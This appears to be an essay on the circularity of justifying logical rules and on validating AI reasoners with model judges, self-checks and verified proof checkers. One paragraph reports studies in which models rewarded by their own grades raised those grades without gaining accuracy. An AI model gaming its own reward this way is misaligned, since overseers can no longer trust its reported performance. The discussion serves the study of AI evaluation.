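| 1 | Take any statements of the forms P, "if P, then Q" and Q. Suppose that an arbitrary interpretation makes P and "if P, then Q" true. | Take any statements of the forms "m is an F", "99.999% of Fs are Gs" and "m is a G". Suppose that an arbitrary interpretation makes both premises true. |
| 2 | By the meaning of "if", if the interpretation makes P true, it makes Q true. | By the meaning of the premises, m is one of the Fs on this interpretation, and 99.999% of them are Gs. |
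| 3 | By **modus ponens**, it makes Q true. | By **statistical inference**, m is one of the Gs, so it makes "m is a G" true. |
| 4 | So, if it makes P and "if P, then Q" true, it makes Q true. | So, if it makes both premises true, it makes "m is a G" true. |
| 5 | The case was arbitrary, so this holds in every case. Modus ponens is valid. | The case was arbitrary, so this holds in every case. Statistical inference is valid. |

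Argument SI obviously can't give Sasha a good reason to believe its conclusion, so one of its steps must be irrational. Step 1 only makes a supposition, and step 2 is correct. Step 3 uses a rule she is rational to use. Step 4 is also reasonable, because if we know that 99% of little boys like chocolate, we can be confident that if Joey is a little boy, he likes chocolate. The irrational step must therefore be step 5.

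Logic textbooks allow students to generalise from a case if it is arbitrary, meaning that they have dropped any assumptions they made about it. Sasha meets this condition in Argument SI. Dogramaci infers that the condition is too weak, and that we overlook this because mathematics classes use only valid rules.

He considers several ways to strengthen it. One would let Sasha generalise only if she recognises that her earlier steps passed on all of her confidence. But someone still wondering about modus ponens won't pass on exactly 100%, and she could hardly notice a difference of 0.001%. Another would require her earlier steps to use only rules that no further information can upset. But further information can upset modus ponens too. Suppose you believe that George is crying, and that if he is crying he is unhappy. If you then learn that he is cheerfully rehearsing for a play, you should give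 up a premise rather than conclude that he is unhappy.

Dogramaci's own condition is that Sasha must rationally take her earlier reasoning to preserve truth in all the cases she is generalising to. Here those cases are all interpretations, and reasoning that preserves truth in every interpretation is valid. So in Argument SI she would need a reason to believe that statistical inference is valid, and she has none. In Argument MP she would need a reason to believe that modus ponens is valid, which the argument was meant to give her. He therefore calls Argument MP redundant. Its steps are rational for someone who already has a justification for its conclusion, but it adds nothing to that justification.

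Part of his case for this condition is that small doubts add up. Suppose Sasha checked 100,000 things one at a time, with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong about each. She should be about 37% confident that she was right about all of them. She can avoid this loss of confidence if she sees directly that the same steps preserve truth for everything in the class. If she relied on a long list of separate judgements about the steps, her doubts would add up again.

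### Can the argument avoid generalising?

One could recast Argument MP as a proof by contradiction. Suppose some interpretation makes P and "if P, then Q" true and Q false. By modus ponens, that interpretation also makes Q true. This is a contradiction, so no such interpretation exists. Dogramaci replies that the reasoner has refuted only one arbitrary counterexample and must still generalise to rule out the others. Sasha could "refute" counterexamples to statistical inference in the same way.

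One could also use the letters P and Q as blanks and prove "if P and if P then Q, then Q" without mentioning interpretations. This is the form of the snow argument without its fourth line, and it works equally well for statistical inference. Besides, a pattern with blanks isn't yet the statement that *every* inference of the pattern preserves truth.

Some formal systems have modus ponens as their only rule and put everything else into axioms, so their proofs contain no step of generalisation. Dogramaci shows how to derive the validity of modus ponens in one such system. But Sasha needs a reason to believe its axioms. One of them is, roughly, that if all Fs are G whenever they are H, and everything is both F and H, then everything is G. Anyone trying to establish a principle like that would reason about an arbitrary object and then generalise.

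Justifying two rules by means of each other doesn't help either. In Dogramaci's example, Sasha uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that takes "A or B" and "not A" to "B", to argue that modus ponens is valid, and then uses modus ponens to argue the same for disjunctive syllogism. Each argument has the other's conclusion among its premises, so neither can come first. Dogramaci also rejects scepticism, and he thinks that inductive evidence is too weak to account for how sure we are. He concludes that our knowledge of validity is ultimately non-inferential. On his view, people find it obvious that modus ponens can't lead from truths to a falsehood, and this intuition justifies their belief that it is valid.

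### Replies to Dogramaci

A defender might put the mistake in Argument SI earlier, at step 3, on the grounds that statistical inference is reasonable for a case picked at random but not for an arbitrary case, which stands in for all cases, including the exceptional ones. Dogramaci answers that an arbitrary case is still a particular case, and we may reason about it as we would about Joey. Even if he is wrong, the defender has to explain how Sasha distinguishes the rules she may use on arbitrary cases from those she may not.

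Sasha might generalise by habit. Dogramaci insists that she must have a rational attitude towards her earlier reasoning, because he can't see how she could otherwise keep track of whether it preserves truth. But her habit need only depend on which rule she used. If she generalises after modus ponens and never after statistical inference, she will generalise reliably without any belief about validity. Many students of geometry probably do this. It would also be odd to let Sasha use modus ponens without a belief about its validity and then demand that belief two steps later.

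This seems to be the defender's best reply, but it has a drawback. A person with the habit of generalising after affirming the consequent would notice nothing wrong. To explain why Sasha's habit justifies her and this person's doesn't, the defender must say that Sasha's is in fact reliable or that her rule is meaning-constituting. Neither Sasha nor the other person can check this by going through the argument again.

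Another way out is to appeal to Wright's unearned entitlement. If Sasha may trust modus ponens without evidence, perhaps she may also trust that her earlier steps preserved truth. Dogramaci notes that Wright thinks people can gain knowledge of validity from a rule-circular argument, but that their claim to have this knowledge rests only on entitlement. The gain is doubtful on Dogramaci's principles, because a conclusion gets no more support than its basis has, and Sasha's basis is only trust.

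The defender could also make a weaker claim. Dogramaci doesn't object to an argument that one particular modus ponens inference preserves truth, because that argument doesn't need step 5. The objection doesn't apply to Dummett's explanations either. But Boghossian wanted to justify the general belief that modus ponens preserves truth, and neither the argument nor the explanations would do that.

Dogramaci's alternative also has a bad company problem. He thinks that intuitions are fundamental to rationality and that reliability is irrelevant to it. But affirming the consequent seems obviously right to many people until they see a counterexample, and the rules for classes that led to Russell's paradox still seem obvious to most people when they first see them. A bad rule can pass a test of intuition just by seeming right, without the argument that a rule-circular test requires.

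## From justifying a rule to validating a reasoner

In the philosophers' examples, the same person usually both uses a rule and judges it. Checking an AI system involves a reasoner, which produces arguments, and an evaluator, which accepts or rejects them. The evaluator may be a person, a proof checker, a model judge, or the reasoner itself, prompted to check again. People often object that an evaluator relies on the same rules as the reasoner. How serious this is depends on what the two have in common.

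### What an evaluator can share with a reasoner

| They share | For example | The evaluator will miss |
|---|---|---|
| a valid rule | modus ponens | nothing, as far as this rule is concerned |
| an invalid rule or habit | affirming the consequent | arguments that depend on it |
| a standard for good arguments | "the final answer must be right" | faults that the standard ignores |
| the model itself | a language model that grades its own proof | whatever the model regularly gets wrong |

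Suppose the reasoner uses modus ponens to conclude that the library is shut, and the evaluator uses modus ponens to approve the step. The approval is correct, and sharing the rule did no harm. An evaluator that avoided modus ponens to be independent would be much worse, because it could not apply its own instructions to the argument.

If a reasoner and its evaluator both affirm the consequent, the evaluator approves the steps it ought to catch. Less formal shared habits can have the same effect, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of truth or forgetting to check for division by zero.

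Two evaluators can reason quite differently and still share a standard, as an example from Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows. A worked solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty kinds of solution. A judge whose instructions mention only the final answer can distinguish only ten. Longer instructions won't help unless they mention the reasoning, and neither will a cleverer judge that follows the same instructions. Any judge whose instructions leave out the reasoning will give full marks to a student whose two mistakes happen to cancel out.

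A checker has the most in common with the reasoner when a model grades its own work. The rules and false beliefs are the same, and so are the standards unless the prompt changes them. Different models can also share habits, and experiments have measured how often their errors coincide. But even a model and its exact copy don't necessarily make all the same mistakes.

### Slips and faults

A slip is a mistake in applying a rule that the reasoner normally applies correctly. Someone who knows how to add may forget to carry a one, and will probably get the right total if they add the column again. A fault is a mistake in the rule itself. Someone who believes that 7 times 8 is 54 will get the same wrong answer however often they repeat the calculation.

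A self-check can therefore catch slips. A language model that read an "if" sentence backwards on its first attempt may well read it correctly on the second. But if it habitually affirms the consequent, it will repeat the error. A rough test is to have the reasoner repeat the task several times. Errors that appear in only some attempts are slips, while those that appear every time are probably faults. The test is rough because confusing notation could cause the same slip every time.

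### Which doubts a check has to answer

In Dummett's terms, validating a reasoner is closer to persuading a doubter than to explaining a rule to someone who already trusts it. People validate a reasoner because they don't yet know whether to rely on it, so they need suasive reasons, which are reasons that could persuade someone with that doubt.

An evaluator has to be independent only of whatever is in doubt. Suppose a hospital suspects that a model makes mistakes when it converts drug doses between units. An evaluator that looks up each conversion in a published table can settle the matter, and it can reason by modus ponens because nobody at the hospital doubts that rule. A program that copied its conversions from the model can't settle it, however different the program is in other ways. If the hospital later doubts the table, it will need an evaluator that doesn't rely on the table.

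Both sides may share whatever is not in doubt. Users can apply this principle to decide what to require of a check, but not to determine whether they have doubted the right things, so a fallacy that nobody suspects can go unnoticed.

### What a shared fallacy does to a pass

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of every 1,000 arguments a reasoner produces, 900 are sound, meaning every step is correct, and 100 rest on a fallacy F. An evaluator passes 95% of the sound arguments. It passes all 100 fallacious arguments if it shares F, but only 10 if it doesn't.

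| | Sound arguments passed | F-arguments passed | Chance that a passed argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | – | – | 90% |
| One that shares F | 855 | 100 | 89.5% |
| One that does not share F | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |
| Three that share F, unanimous | about 772 | 100 | 88.5% |
| Three that do not share F, unanimous | about 772 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

A pass from the evaluator that shares F makes an argument slightly less likely to be sound, because the 45 arguments it rejects are all sound. A user who discarded them would lose good work and catch no errors. Yet this evaluator might look like the better of the two, since it agrees with the reasoner about 955 of the 1,000 arguments, compared with 865 for the other.

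Before any check, the odds that an argument is sound are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by the evaluator's pass rate for sound arguments divided by its pass rate for flawed ones. For the evaluator that shares F, this ratio is 0.95 divided by 1, so the odds fall slightly, to 8.55 to 1. For the evaluator that doesn't share F, it is 0.95 divided by 0.1, so the odds rise to 85.5 to 1. An evaluator that partly shares F, passing half of the F-arguments, would raise the odds to 17.1 to 1, or a 94.5% chance of soundness, so its check would be weaker but still useful.

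The figures for three evaluators assume that their other errors are independent. If one evaluator wrongly rejects a sound argument, the next is no more or less likely to do so, and the same is true of wrongly passing an F-argument when they don't share the fallacy. If the three were copies that always gave the same verdict, three passes would be no stronger evidence than one, and the last figure in the table would drop from 99.99% to 98.8%.

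Suppose instead that only 50 of the flawed arguments rest on F and the other 50 contain slips, and that the evaluator shares F but catches nine slips out of ten. It passes 855 sound arguments, 5 with slips and 50 with F, so a pass now raises the chance of soundness from 90% to 94.0%. With three such evaluators the figure is 93.9%, because the first removes most of the slips and the other two reject mostly sound arguments.

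### Goldfinches and fuel gauges

Users rarely know an evaluator's pass rates, so they look for a track record. If they can compile that record only by trusting the evaluator, the record is circular. Philosophers have studied this kind of circularity in connection with the senses.

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect perceptual beliefs, such as someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and check how many are true. If 97% of a large sample are true, perception seems reliable. But to find out whether there was a goldfinch, somebody has to look. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

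Alston calls such an argument epistemically circular. It isn't premise-circular, and it differs from a rule-circular argument because people rely on the truth of the conclusion when they collect the premises, rather than at a step of the reasoning.

Alston's verdict is much like the one Boghossian later reached about rule-circularity. If people can be justified in believing what they see *before* they have any reason to think that perception is reliable, they can be justified in believing the argument's premises, and so its conclusion. The argument can give someone who has always trusted their eyes in practice a reasoned belief that their eyes are reliable. It can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts their reliability, because that person won't accept the premises.

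It also can't help anyone choose between sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later passage in which Alston admits that, by the same reasoning, if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this kind of procedure to asking a man whether he is honest.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, retells Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of finding out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge got it right. She does the same every day, and after ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. She would have credited a gauge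 stuck at "full" with the same record. Vogel calls this reasoning bootstrapping.

Roxanne's mistake is surprisingly hard to locate. If she was justified in believing on the first day that the tank was full, as the gauge read, it follows that the gauge was correct that day. Ten correct readings out of ten then seem to be decent evidence that it is reliable. Barnett concludes that she went wrong at the start, because she was not justified in trusting a questionable gauge about anything, including the fuel. Her conclusion about its reliability is only one result of that mistake.

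Many philosophers resist this because they think people may sometimes believe a source before they have checked it. Otherwise, it is hard to see how anyone could start to learn from their senses. But an exception for the senses need not extend to a fuel gauge or a new AI system, which people can check in other ways. Roxanne could check her gauge by filling the tank at a garage and seeing how many litres it takes.

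Self-graded track records have the same weakness as Roxanne's. Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 problems, asks the same model which of its answers are right, and announces a score of 97%. If the model simply rereads each answer and agrees with it, the score is no better evidence of the model's accuracy than Roxanne's record is of her gauge's. Having the model solve every problem again from the beginning and compare the two answers would catch slips, but it would miss errors caused by a faulty rule that the model applies both times. Similarly, reading a gauge twice would show whether the needle wobbles, but not whether the gauge always reads a quarter of a tank too high.

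Training on such grades can make matters worse. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites a study by Africa and Ting in which models' own grades determined their rewards. The grades went up without a corresponding gain in accuracy. Agolli also cites a study by Shafayat and colleagues in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After prolonged training, its performance suddenly collapsed.

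### Are model judges circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the problem has a deeper cause than any particular model's habits. They describe an AI agent that calls a "risk expert", which is another language model packaged as a tool, to assess a task. The tool returns "high risk", and the software records this as an observation, alongside the results of database queries. The agent then treats a guess as a measurement. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering because the claim gains standing without any new observation or any new inference rule shown to be correct.

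They present a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The system treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's output as an observation, whatever kind of tool it is.
3. Statements that language models generate can affect how much confidence the system places in a claim.

They conclude that circular justification is inevitable. In their view, a stronger judge would not help, and using a model as the judge is circular "by construction" when judge and agent work with the same kind of statement. As a remedy, they propose labeling tools by what they do. Sensors and databases observe, sorting programs compute, and language models generate, and the system should never record what a model generates as an observation.

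The complaint about filing is a good one, because once a log records a guess as an observation, later readers can't tell which it was. Replacing the expert with a better model leaves the log just as misleading. It would also be useful to know when a claim marked "validated" is supported only by another model's opinion.

The conclusion about circularity doesn't follow, though. The proof describes the judge's statement as the product of "the same epistemic process" as the agent's, but the three assumptions guarantee only that the two statements are of the same type. A mathematician's theorem and a referee's report are also statements of the same type, and the referee's approval is still evidence for the theorem if the referee would probably have noticed a mistake. In the numerical example, the evaluator that doesn't share F could be a language model. Its pass raises the chance of soundness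 to 98.8% because of its pass rates, which people can measure using arguments whose soundness they have established in some other way. The judge's verdict is then like the reading of a gauge that Roxanne has tested at the garage.

A stronger model can improve these rates, so capability does affect how reliable a verdict is. A judge may also identify a specific error. If it reports that the seventh line of a proof divides by zero, the user can check that line without trusting the judge.

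Romanchuk and Bondar's own standard also has a gap. They count a rule as validated when its correctness is "externally established", and they give mathematical derivations as an example. But those derivations use modus ponens themselves, so they can't provide external support for the most basic rules. If circularity at that level invalidated a check, it would also invalidate the checks they recommend.

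### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Mahran raises a different problem. Every evaluator has some inputs it can't tell apart, and it has to give them the same verdict. The judge that reads only final answers can't distinguish a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, so it can't discover this limit by examining solutions one at a time. We need a sharper evaluator to find the limit, but that evaluator has limits of its own, and Mahran writes that this regress "has no privileged end point".

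The theory explains why adding judges often helps so little. Another judge increases what a group can distinguish only if it separates a pair of things that no judge in the group could separate before. A second judge of final answers adds nothing. A judge that reads only the reasoning would be useless at checking answers, but together with a judge of final answers it can distinguish all twenty kinds of solution.

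Mahran, however, treats each evaluator as always giving the same verdict on the same input, so his theory does not cover slips, which a repeated check can catch. He acknowledges that real evaluators are noisier. He also points out that telling two things apart is not the same as judging them correctly. A person who affirms the consequent can see that "P, so Q" and "Q, so P" are different steps and still approve of both. Replacing them with someone who makes finer distinctions but follows the same bad rule would not improve the check.

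Nobody can finish the regress, but a user doesn't usually need to. Alston made a similar point about people. Someone who insists on showing that all their premises are justified, and then that the premises of that argument are too, will soon be using the reliability of perception to support itself. Alston concludes that people can show that any belief they choose to question is justified, but they can't show this for all their beliefs together. He compares this to tying something down with a rope. We can fasten it as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that one, forever.

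In the same way, a hospital worried about unit conversions can stop once it has checked them by a method it has no reason to doubt. The evaluators also don't each need to be sharper than the last. Mahran expects that evaluators built differently will usually each notice some things the others miss, so they can check one another. But none of them can find the blind spots they all share.

### Should a self-assessment have a veto?

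If a model can find some of its own mistakes, designers might make it withdraw every conclusion it judges unjustified. Agolli calls this rule the veto and argues that it can do harm even when the model's self-assessments are very accurate.

He imagines an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions. In each case, a usually reliable evaluator has warned that the reasoning is probably defective. The warning is right 900 times. The agent decides whether to keep a conclusion on the basis of some internal signal, such as its confidence, which is a good guide to whether its reasoning was sound. A separate part of the agent assesses whether the conclusion is justified, using other information and with no access to that signal. Agolli's invented figures come out like this:

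| The agent | Its self-assessment | Reasoning sound | Reasoning defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the conclusion | approves | 38 | 1 |
| keeps the conclusion | rejects | 57 | 44 |
| drops the conclusion | approves | 2 | 19 |
| drops the conclusion | rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right 920 times out of 1,000. But the veto matters only in the second row, where the agent would keep a conclusion but its self-assessment rejects it. There, the self-assessment is wrong 57 times out of 101. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in these cases, because in most of the cases it gets right, the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway.

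Agolli doesn't conclude that the agent should ignore its self-assessment. When the agent keeps a conclusion, its reasoning is sound in 38 of 39 cases if the self-assessment approves, but in only 57 of 101 if it objects. An objection is therefore a good reason to check the conclusion before reporting it, even if it isn't a good enough reason to withdraw it.

How far this counts against the veto depends on the stakes. Agolli assumes that keeping a defective conclusion does as much harm as keeping a sound one does good, so the disputed conclusions are worth keeping by 57 to 44. If the harm is more than about 1.3 times the good, as it might well be for drug doses, the veto is the better choice. It is also uncertain whether any real system is like the agent in the example. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a program that read a model's internal states picked out the model's errors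 better than the model did when asked, scoring 0.85 against 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But that work concerned whether answers were correct, and Agolli says no study has yet measured a signal of whether the reasoning was sound.

Another of Agolli's results requires no assumption about how models work internally. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each with 100 that are well reasoned. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. Of the 140 kept, 95 are well reasoned in the first group but only 45 in the second. The agent and its self-assessment disagree equally often in both groups, yet the veto would do harm in the first and good in the second. Somebody who counts only agreements and disagreements can't tell the groups apart. They have to examine some of the disputed reasoning by other means to find out which side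 to correct.

This also explains how an agent could learn from its own record without doing what Roxanne did, which was to compare her gauge only with itself. If somebody has checked the conclusions the agent kept in the past against the facts, its decision to keep a new one is real evidence.

### Using a mind to examine itself

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, defends reasoning about one's own reasoning. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as a fairly ordinary question, which we can approach by asking how well brains do on various kinds of problem and what their history would lead us to expect. Natural selection shaped brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a reason for caution, but it would also have eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience. He uses his brain to think this through and argues that he has nothing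 else to use, since even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be his own.

He contrasts this with declaring an assumption to be beyond question. Someone who uses their reasoning to examine that same reasoning can still discover that something is wrong. He gives the example of people who lose their religion. They notice problems while they still believe, without first emptying their minds and starting again from nothing. For instance, they notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that the God who speaks in their hearts can't tell them the hundredth digit of pi.

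Yudkowsky also explains why some circular justifications are worthless. His example is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the writing to the mass of any atom, so the second sentence could be true only by a miracle. By contrast, there is a plausible account of how evolution and experience could have made human reasoning fairly accurate. He admits that this won't stop a determined person from treating a scrap of paper that reads "Trust me" as respectable self-examination. Followers of counter-induction can also defend their method in its own terms. He offers no test that would settle such cases for everybody.

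His defence works best for a mind with many methods and a steady supply of new observations. Such a mind can use arithmetic to check its memory, and its eyes to check a theory. A language model can likewise run a program to test its own algebra, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the result because the model ran the test itself. The defence is much weaker when a single habit affects every part of the check. If the model affirms the consequent whenever it reasons about evidence, it will do so when it reasons about the evidence for its own reliability.

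Yudkowsky was also asking what a mind should do when it has only itself to work with. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system can use other people, instruments, proof checkers and differently trained models, so for them his question about what else one could use has an answer. They will still reason by modus ponens when they weigh the results, but their doubts were about the AI system, not modus ponens.

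## What a proof checker can establish about its own rules

Proof checkers are the easiest to study of the evaluators that share their rules with the reasoner, because their programmers have written the rules down. The proof checker HOL Light has ten basic rules. One of them takes "P if and only if Q" and "P" to "Q", and HOL Light derives ordinary modus ponens from it. In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying the function to a proof of P is a modus ponens step. Anyone who tries to affirm the consequent has to give the function a proof of Q, and Lean's kernel rejects this because the function accepts only proofs of P.

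Because a proof checker's rules are explicit, mathematicians can prove things about them, even inside the checker itself. But in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A formal system is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction, which logicians abbreviate as "False". In ordinary logic, anyone who has proved False can go on to prove anything at all, as people who reason with "tonk" can. Gödel's theorem concerns any system T that meets these conditions:

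- T is consistent.
- A computer program could list T's axioms.
- T can prove enough elementary arithmetic.

The theorem is that T does not prove that T is consistent. Consistency can be expressed in arithmetic because a proof is a string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. "T is consistent" then means that no number encodes a proof of False.

There is also a condition on how we define "proves". Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem needs the following to hold for all statements P and Q:

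1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
2. T proves that if □(if P, then Q) and □P, then □Q.
3. T proves that if □P, then □□P.

The second line means that applying modus ponens to statements T proves always gives another statement T proves. To see why this matters, suppose a programmer makes a checker reject any proof whose last line is False. T can then trivially prove that the checker never accepts a proof of False. But if the old rules were inconsistent, the change only hides the contradiction, because the checker will still accept proofs of "the moon is hollow" and "if the moon is hollow, then False", and reject only the last step to False.

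A proof in T of T's own consistency would not reassure someone who suspects that T is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's theorem, among systems that meet its other conditions, only inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so such a proof would be a reason to stop using T.

Consistency is also a weak requirement, since a consistent system can have a false axiom. If T is consistent, adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" produces another consistent system, because T cannot refute that axiom.

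The truth-table argument for modus ponens can be carried out by adding the word "true" to T, with axioms that copy the truth tables. The word has to be added because, as Alfred Tarski showed, a system like T cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. The enlarged system proves in a line or two that every modus ponens step preserves truth, and logicians have shown that at this stage it yields no new theorems of arithmetic. Proving that *every theorem* of T is true also requires induction along proofs of any length, using sentences that contain the word "true". Once we allow that induction, the enlarged system can prove that T is consistent, so it is stronger than T. A system can therefore justify modus ponens with a small addition, but it can't establish the truth of everything that its axioms and rules produce together.

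### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved, more generally, that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. So T can prove that its proofs of P are trustworthy only when it can prove P anyway.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then P". (Curry's paradox, which threatened Simchen's self-citing premise, uses a sentence of nearly the same form, but L is harmless because it is about what T proves, not about what is true.) Assume that T proves "if □P, then P".

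1. T proves "if L, then if □L, then P", because of how we built L.
2. So, by the first two conditions on □, T proves "if □L, then if □□L, then □P".
3. By the third condition, T proves "if □L, then □□L".
4. From lines 2 and 3, T proves "if □L, then □P".
5. With the assumption, this gives "if □L, then P".
6. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By the first condition, T then proves □L.
8. By modus ponens on lines 5 and 7, T proves P.

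Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we put False in place of P. "If T proves False, then False" means that T is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it proves False.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to an agent that builds its own successor. An agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same (LessWrong, *tiling agents*).

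Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same policy and also uses T. The agent can prove that whenever the successor opens a valve, T proves that opening it is safe. But it also needs to get from "T proves that it is safe" to "it is safe", for actions that neither of them has thought of yet. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe beforehand, which would leave little reason to build a successor.

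The agent could instead give its successor a weaker system that T can prove sound. But that successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The agent uses T without having proved that T is sound, yet it can't approve of an exact copy that does the same. The agent resembles Boghossian's blind reasoner, who may use modus ponens before having any argument for it. One could conclude that requiring a proof was the mistake, and that a sensible agent should trust its copy as much as it trusts itself, even without a proof. That seems reasonable for a copy, but it would also lead an agent with a bad system to trust another agent with the same bad system.

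The obstacle affects an idealised agent that acts only on proofs. Present AI systems don't work like that, and Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to agents that weigh probabilities. The obstacle also concerns blanket trust in the successor's proofs. If the successor had to submit its proof each time before touching a valve, the first agent could check it line by line and would need no general belief about T. People use proof checkers this way.

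### What verified checkers prove

Gödel's theorem still allows two useful kinds of proof about a checker. One shows that the program correctly implements the rules in its specification. A theory T may well be able to prove this about a checker for T, since a program can correctly implement unsound rules. The other shows that the rules are sound, given some assumption that goes beyond them.

Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, attempted a combination of the two in 2006. HOL Light's kernel was only about 400 lines long, and Harrison described most of it in HOL Light's own language. Gödel's theorem ruled out a direct proof that the rules were consistent, so Harrison proved two neighbouring results:

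- With one extra axiom, HOL Light proves that its usual system is consistent. The axiom provides a universe of sets large enough to interpret everything the system can talk about.
- With no extra axiom, HOL Light proves that a weaker system is consistent, namely the usual one without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects.

Neither result would satisfy someone who doubted the whole system, but Harrison's doubt was specifically about the code that renames variables, and he settled it using rules that were not in doubt. Nearly all the programming mistakes in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables. A careless program might take "the function that turns every x into y", replace y with x, and get "the function that turns every x into x", which is a different function. Mistakes like this cause contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about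 the weaker system would have exposed them.

HOL Light itself checked Harrison's proof that it had no faults, so a fault in it might have let a bogus proof through. Harrison gives two replies. First, it would be quite a coincidence if a fault that nobody had noticed elsewhere affected exactly this proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a checker with a similar logic but a very different internal design, which is unlikely to contain the same programming mistake. The first reply is fair as long as nobody is looking for faults to exploit. The strength of the second depends on how independent the other checker is.

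*Candle* (2025) closes some gaps that Harrison left. His model omitted the rules for introducing definitions and did not cover OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, which he knew had a weakness. Candle is a clone of HOL Light with a proof that covers its machine code. The proof shows that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. The developers proved this in HOL4, another checker for that logic, so they too had to assume a large enough universe of sets. They also assumed that the computer's hardware works as described.

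Lean is harder to verify because its rules are more complicated. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean 4, the current version. The checker is written in Lean so that people can prove things about it in Lean. It could check Lean's entire mathematical library, Mathlib, taking 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel, but the proofs about it were far from complete. Carneiro had shown that the rules of the previous version, Lean 3, were consistent if standard set theory with some additional very large sets is consistent, but Lean 4 added features that the argument did not cover.

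Carneiro also found that a technical lemma was wrong in his earlier published proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. He still believes the result but now lists it as a conjecture. The consistency proof still holds because it could be completed another way. A later version of *Lean4Lean* adds proofs that parts of the kernel are correct and reports one soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of False.

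| | What is proved | Proved in | What it takes for granted or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harrison's model of HOL Light** | the rules are sound, in a detailed model of the kernel | HOL Light, with an axiom added or removed | definitions and the programming language |
| **Candle** | everything the machine code exports is valid | HOL4 | a large universe of sets and the hardware |
| **Lean4Lean** | some properties of Lean's rules, and correctness of parts of the checker | Lean | several conjectures and the remaining parts |

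All these proofs use modus ponens, and so do the checkers they are about. But the proofs could have failed, as Dummett required of a worthwhile explanation. Carneiro did get stuck, and a renaming mistake in Harrison's model would have prevented Harrison from proving his theorem.

### How a small kernel makes an untrusted prover useful

A proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. Proof checkers therefore separate the two jobs. Large programs, which nobody needs to trust, search for a proof and write it out in full, and the kernel then checks each step. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. A language model can be one of these untrusted programs. The kernel accepts its proof if each step follows the rules, even if the model guessed the proof or found it through a chain of fallacies.

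Unlike a model judge, the kernel has no tendency to commit fallacies unless a programmer has introduced one, so it would correspond to the evaluator that does not share F in the numerical example. The kernel and the model both use modus ponens, but that matters only to someone who doubts modus ponens.

In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because, after a year of obsessing over the proof, he still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to the slides of a June 2026 talk (Lean, 2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof. A checker that used the rules of logic could help because Scholze doubted a long argument, not those rules.

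AI has since taken over much of the writing of formal proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked in September that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean code themselves. The week before, Anthropic had formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and "hardly caused a stir". The post also described mathematicians using Lean to claim a theorem before writing up a proof that people can follow. In those cases Lean's kernel may be the only thing that has checked the proof, so its mistakes matter more than they used to.

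A kernel can go wrong because its written rules are unsound or because its code doesn't follow them. Carneiro describes three ways to guard against this: test the program, write it again independently, and prove it correct. He thinks testing works less well for soundness bugs, which tend to occur in cases the programmer never considered. Several groups have written Lean kernels from scratch. Besides the official C++ kernel, there are nanoda and nanobruijn, both in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean. A public website runs them and compares their results. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a fault, and a developer can find out which without trusting either.

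### The faults of 2026

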